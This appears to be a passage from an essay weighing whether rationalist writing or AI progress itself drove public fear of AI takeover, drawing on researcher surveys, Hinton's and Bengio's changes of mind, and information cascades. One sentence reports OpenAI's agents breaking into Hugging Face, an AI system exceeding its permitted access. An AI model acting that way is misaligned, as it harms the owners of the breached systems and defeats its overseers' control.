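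AI-safety groups have also begun training people to make short videos. In spring 2026, creators who normally covered romance novels, climate change or tech tips gathered in Berkeley for advice on explaining rogue AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes a month-long residence, partly funded by MIRI, where anyone who failed to post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm had to leave the house. Yudkowsky visited, and the singer Grimes joined by video call.

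All this is good evidence of effort, but it counts slightly against the theory that the movement is highly skilled at propaganda. After months of paying for video lessons, the movement got its largest audience from a text post by a researcher most people had never heard of.

### Would people have worried anyway?

The rival explanation is that AI's own progress frightened people, and that rationalists happened to be writing about it at the time. If that progress was the main cause, concern should rise as AI improves, including among people who have never heard of LessWrong, whereas if rationalist essays were the main cause, concern should be highest among their readers.

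The best evidence on this comes from a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company ties. Alexander, who uses the survey to defend AI-safety people's motives, reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted society to give AI-safety research a higher priority.

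"Disempowerment" covers futures in which everybody survives but machines make the important decisions, so the answers are not all predictions of death. Many respondents presumably wrote exactly 10% because it is a round number, and a threshold of 11% might give a much smaller share. The same team's 2023 survey included several questions about such outcomes, and the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question.

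The "over half of AI researchers" figure covers only those who replied, and researchers who worry about AI may also be keener to reply. About 15% of the people the team invited in 2023 took part. If the rate was similar in 2024, the 1,580 answers came from about 10,500 invitations. If half of those who replied were worried, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the others were worried, to 92.5%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is believable, and in 2023 the team paid participants and gave few hints about the subject in advance, which should have brought in some people who were indifferent to it.

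The survey is harder to treat as independent evidence because Grace is one of the early LessWrong writers and MIRI used to house her research group, AI Impacts. The respondents were outsiders, but a rationalist chose to ask them about extinction, and perhaps no academic would otherwise have put that question to thousands of colleagues. The survey therefore supports both sides, since the worry exists well outside the community but the community helped to get it measured and quoted.

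Comparing the groups doesn't support the idea that the essays strongly influenced how much people worry about AI. Fewer than half of Alexander's readers said in his survey that they were worried about existential risk from AI. These people have read more rationalist writing than almost anybody, yet they don't look more frightened than the AI researchers or the general public. The three groups were asked questions too different for exact comparison, but if the essays had such a strong influence, it ought to be easier to see.

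Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fit the rival explanation well. Hinton knew the argument by 2015, when he guessed that superhuman machines would not arrive before 2070, and he kept building neural networks. When he left Google in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, he said he no longer believed that general AI was decades away. His estimates of the chance of disaster have varied. Lichtenberg gives 10% to 20%, and Alexander quotes a range of 10% to 50%. Bengio also dates his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT. Both men could have read Yudkowsky at any time in the previous fifteen years, but they changed their minds after AI systems improved.

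Other events also help explain the timing of the public's interest. Coxon posted several weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg adds opposition to data centres, a cause unrelated to superintelligence. Between February and March 2026, public opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 77% of people in one poll were worried about electricity bills, and governors of both parties had moved to restrict construction. People who were already angry with the industry were ready to hear that one of its employees thought it reckless.

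Chance probably helped too. Lichtenberg mentions "information cascades", in which people sensibly copy one another and stop adding information. Suppose everyone has a private hunch about whether AI is dangerous, and each hunch is right 60% of the time. The first two people say publicly that it is dangerous, but the third has a hunch that it is safe. Starting from even odds, two hunches for danger and one against give (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5, or three to two in favour of danger, so the third person agrees with the first two. The fourth learns nothing from the third and faces the same choice, as does everyone after them, so a million people can end up agreeing on the basis of two hunches.

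A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is little evidence of whether he is right. It is also poor evidence of anyone's power, because small accidents, such as which large account reposts something first, can start a cascade. The survey of researchers is less affected by this problem because they answered without seeing a vote count.

The rival explanation is weaker on why people fear the particular things they fear. Many people could have seen the breach of Hugging Face as an ordinary computer security problem, but they took it as an early sign of losing control of superhuman machines, a scenario that rationalists had spent twenty years refining. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is also typical of how rationalists talk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety wrote a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear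 war, and Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed it. Hinton may have become alarmed on his own, but he signed wording that the Center had already written.

### Starting an idea and controlling the people who hold it

The fear of machines taking over predates the rationalists. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that machines would at some stage take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines until they leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky and his readers deserve a good deal of credit or blame for working out the argument in detail and keeping it alive while most AI researchers ignored it.

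The person who starts an idea may have no say over what others do with it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped write the letter that got Franklin Roosevelt interested in a bomb. In July 1945 he and 69 other scientists signed a petition against using it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman.

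Similarly, in September 2026 Altman and Amodei both loudly warned the public about AI, and Trump promptly rejected the idea of an international slowdown. Altman and Amodei had absorbed the community's fears years earlier and founded companies to build the technology they feared. Yudkowsky wants them to stop. Hubinger, who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, still works at Anthropic even though he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade.
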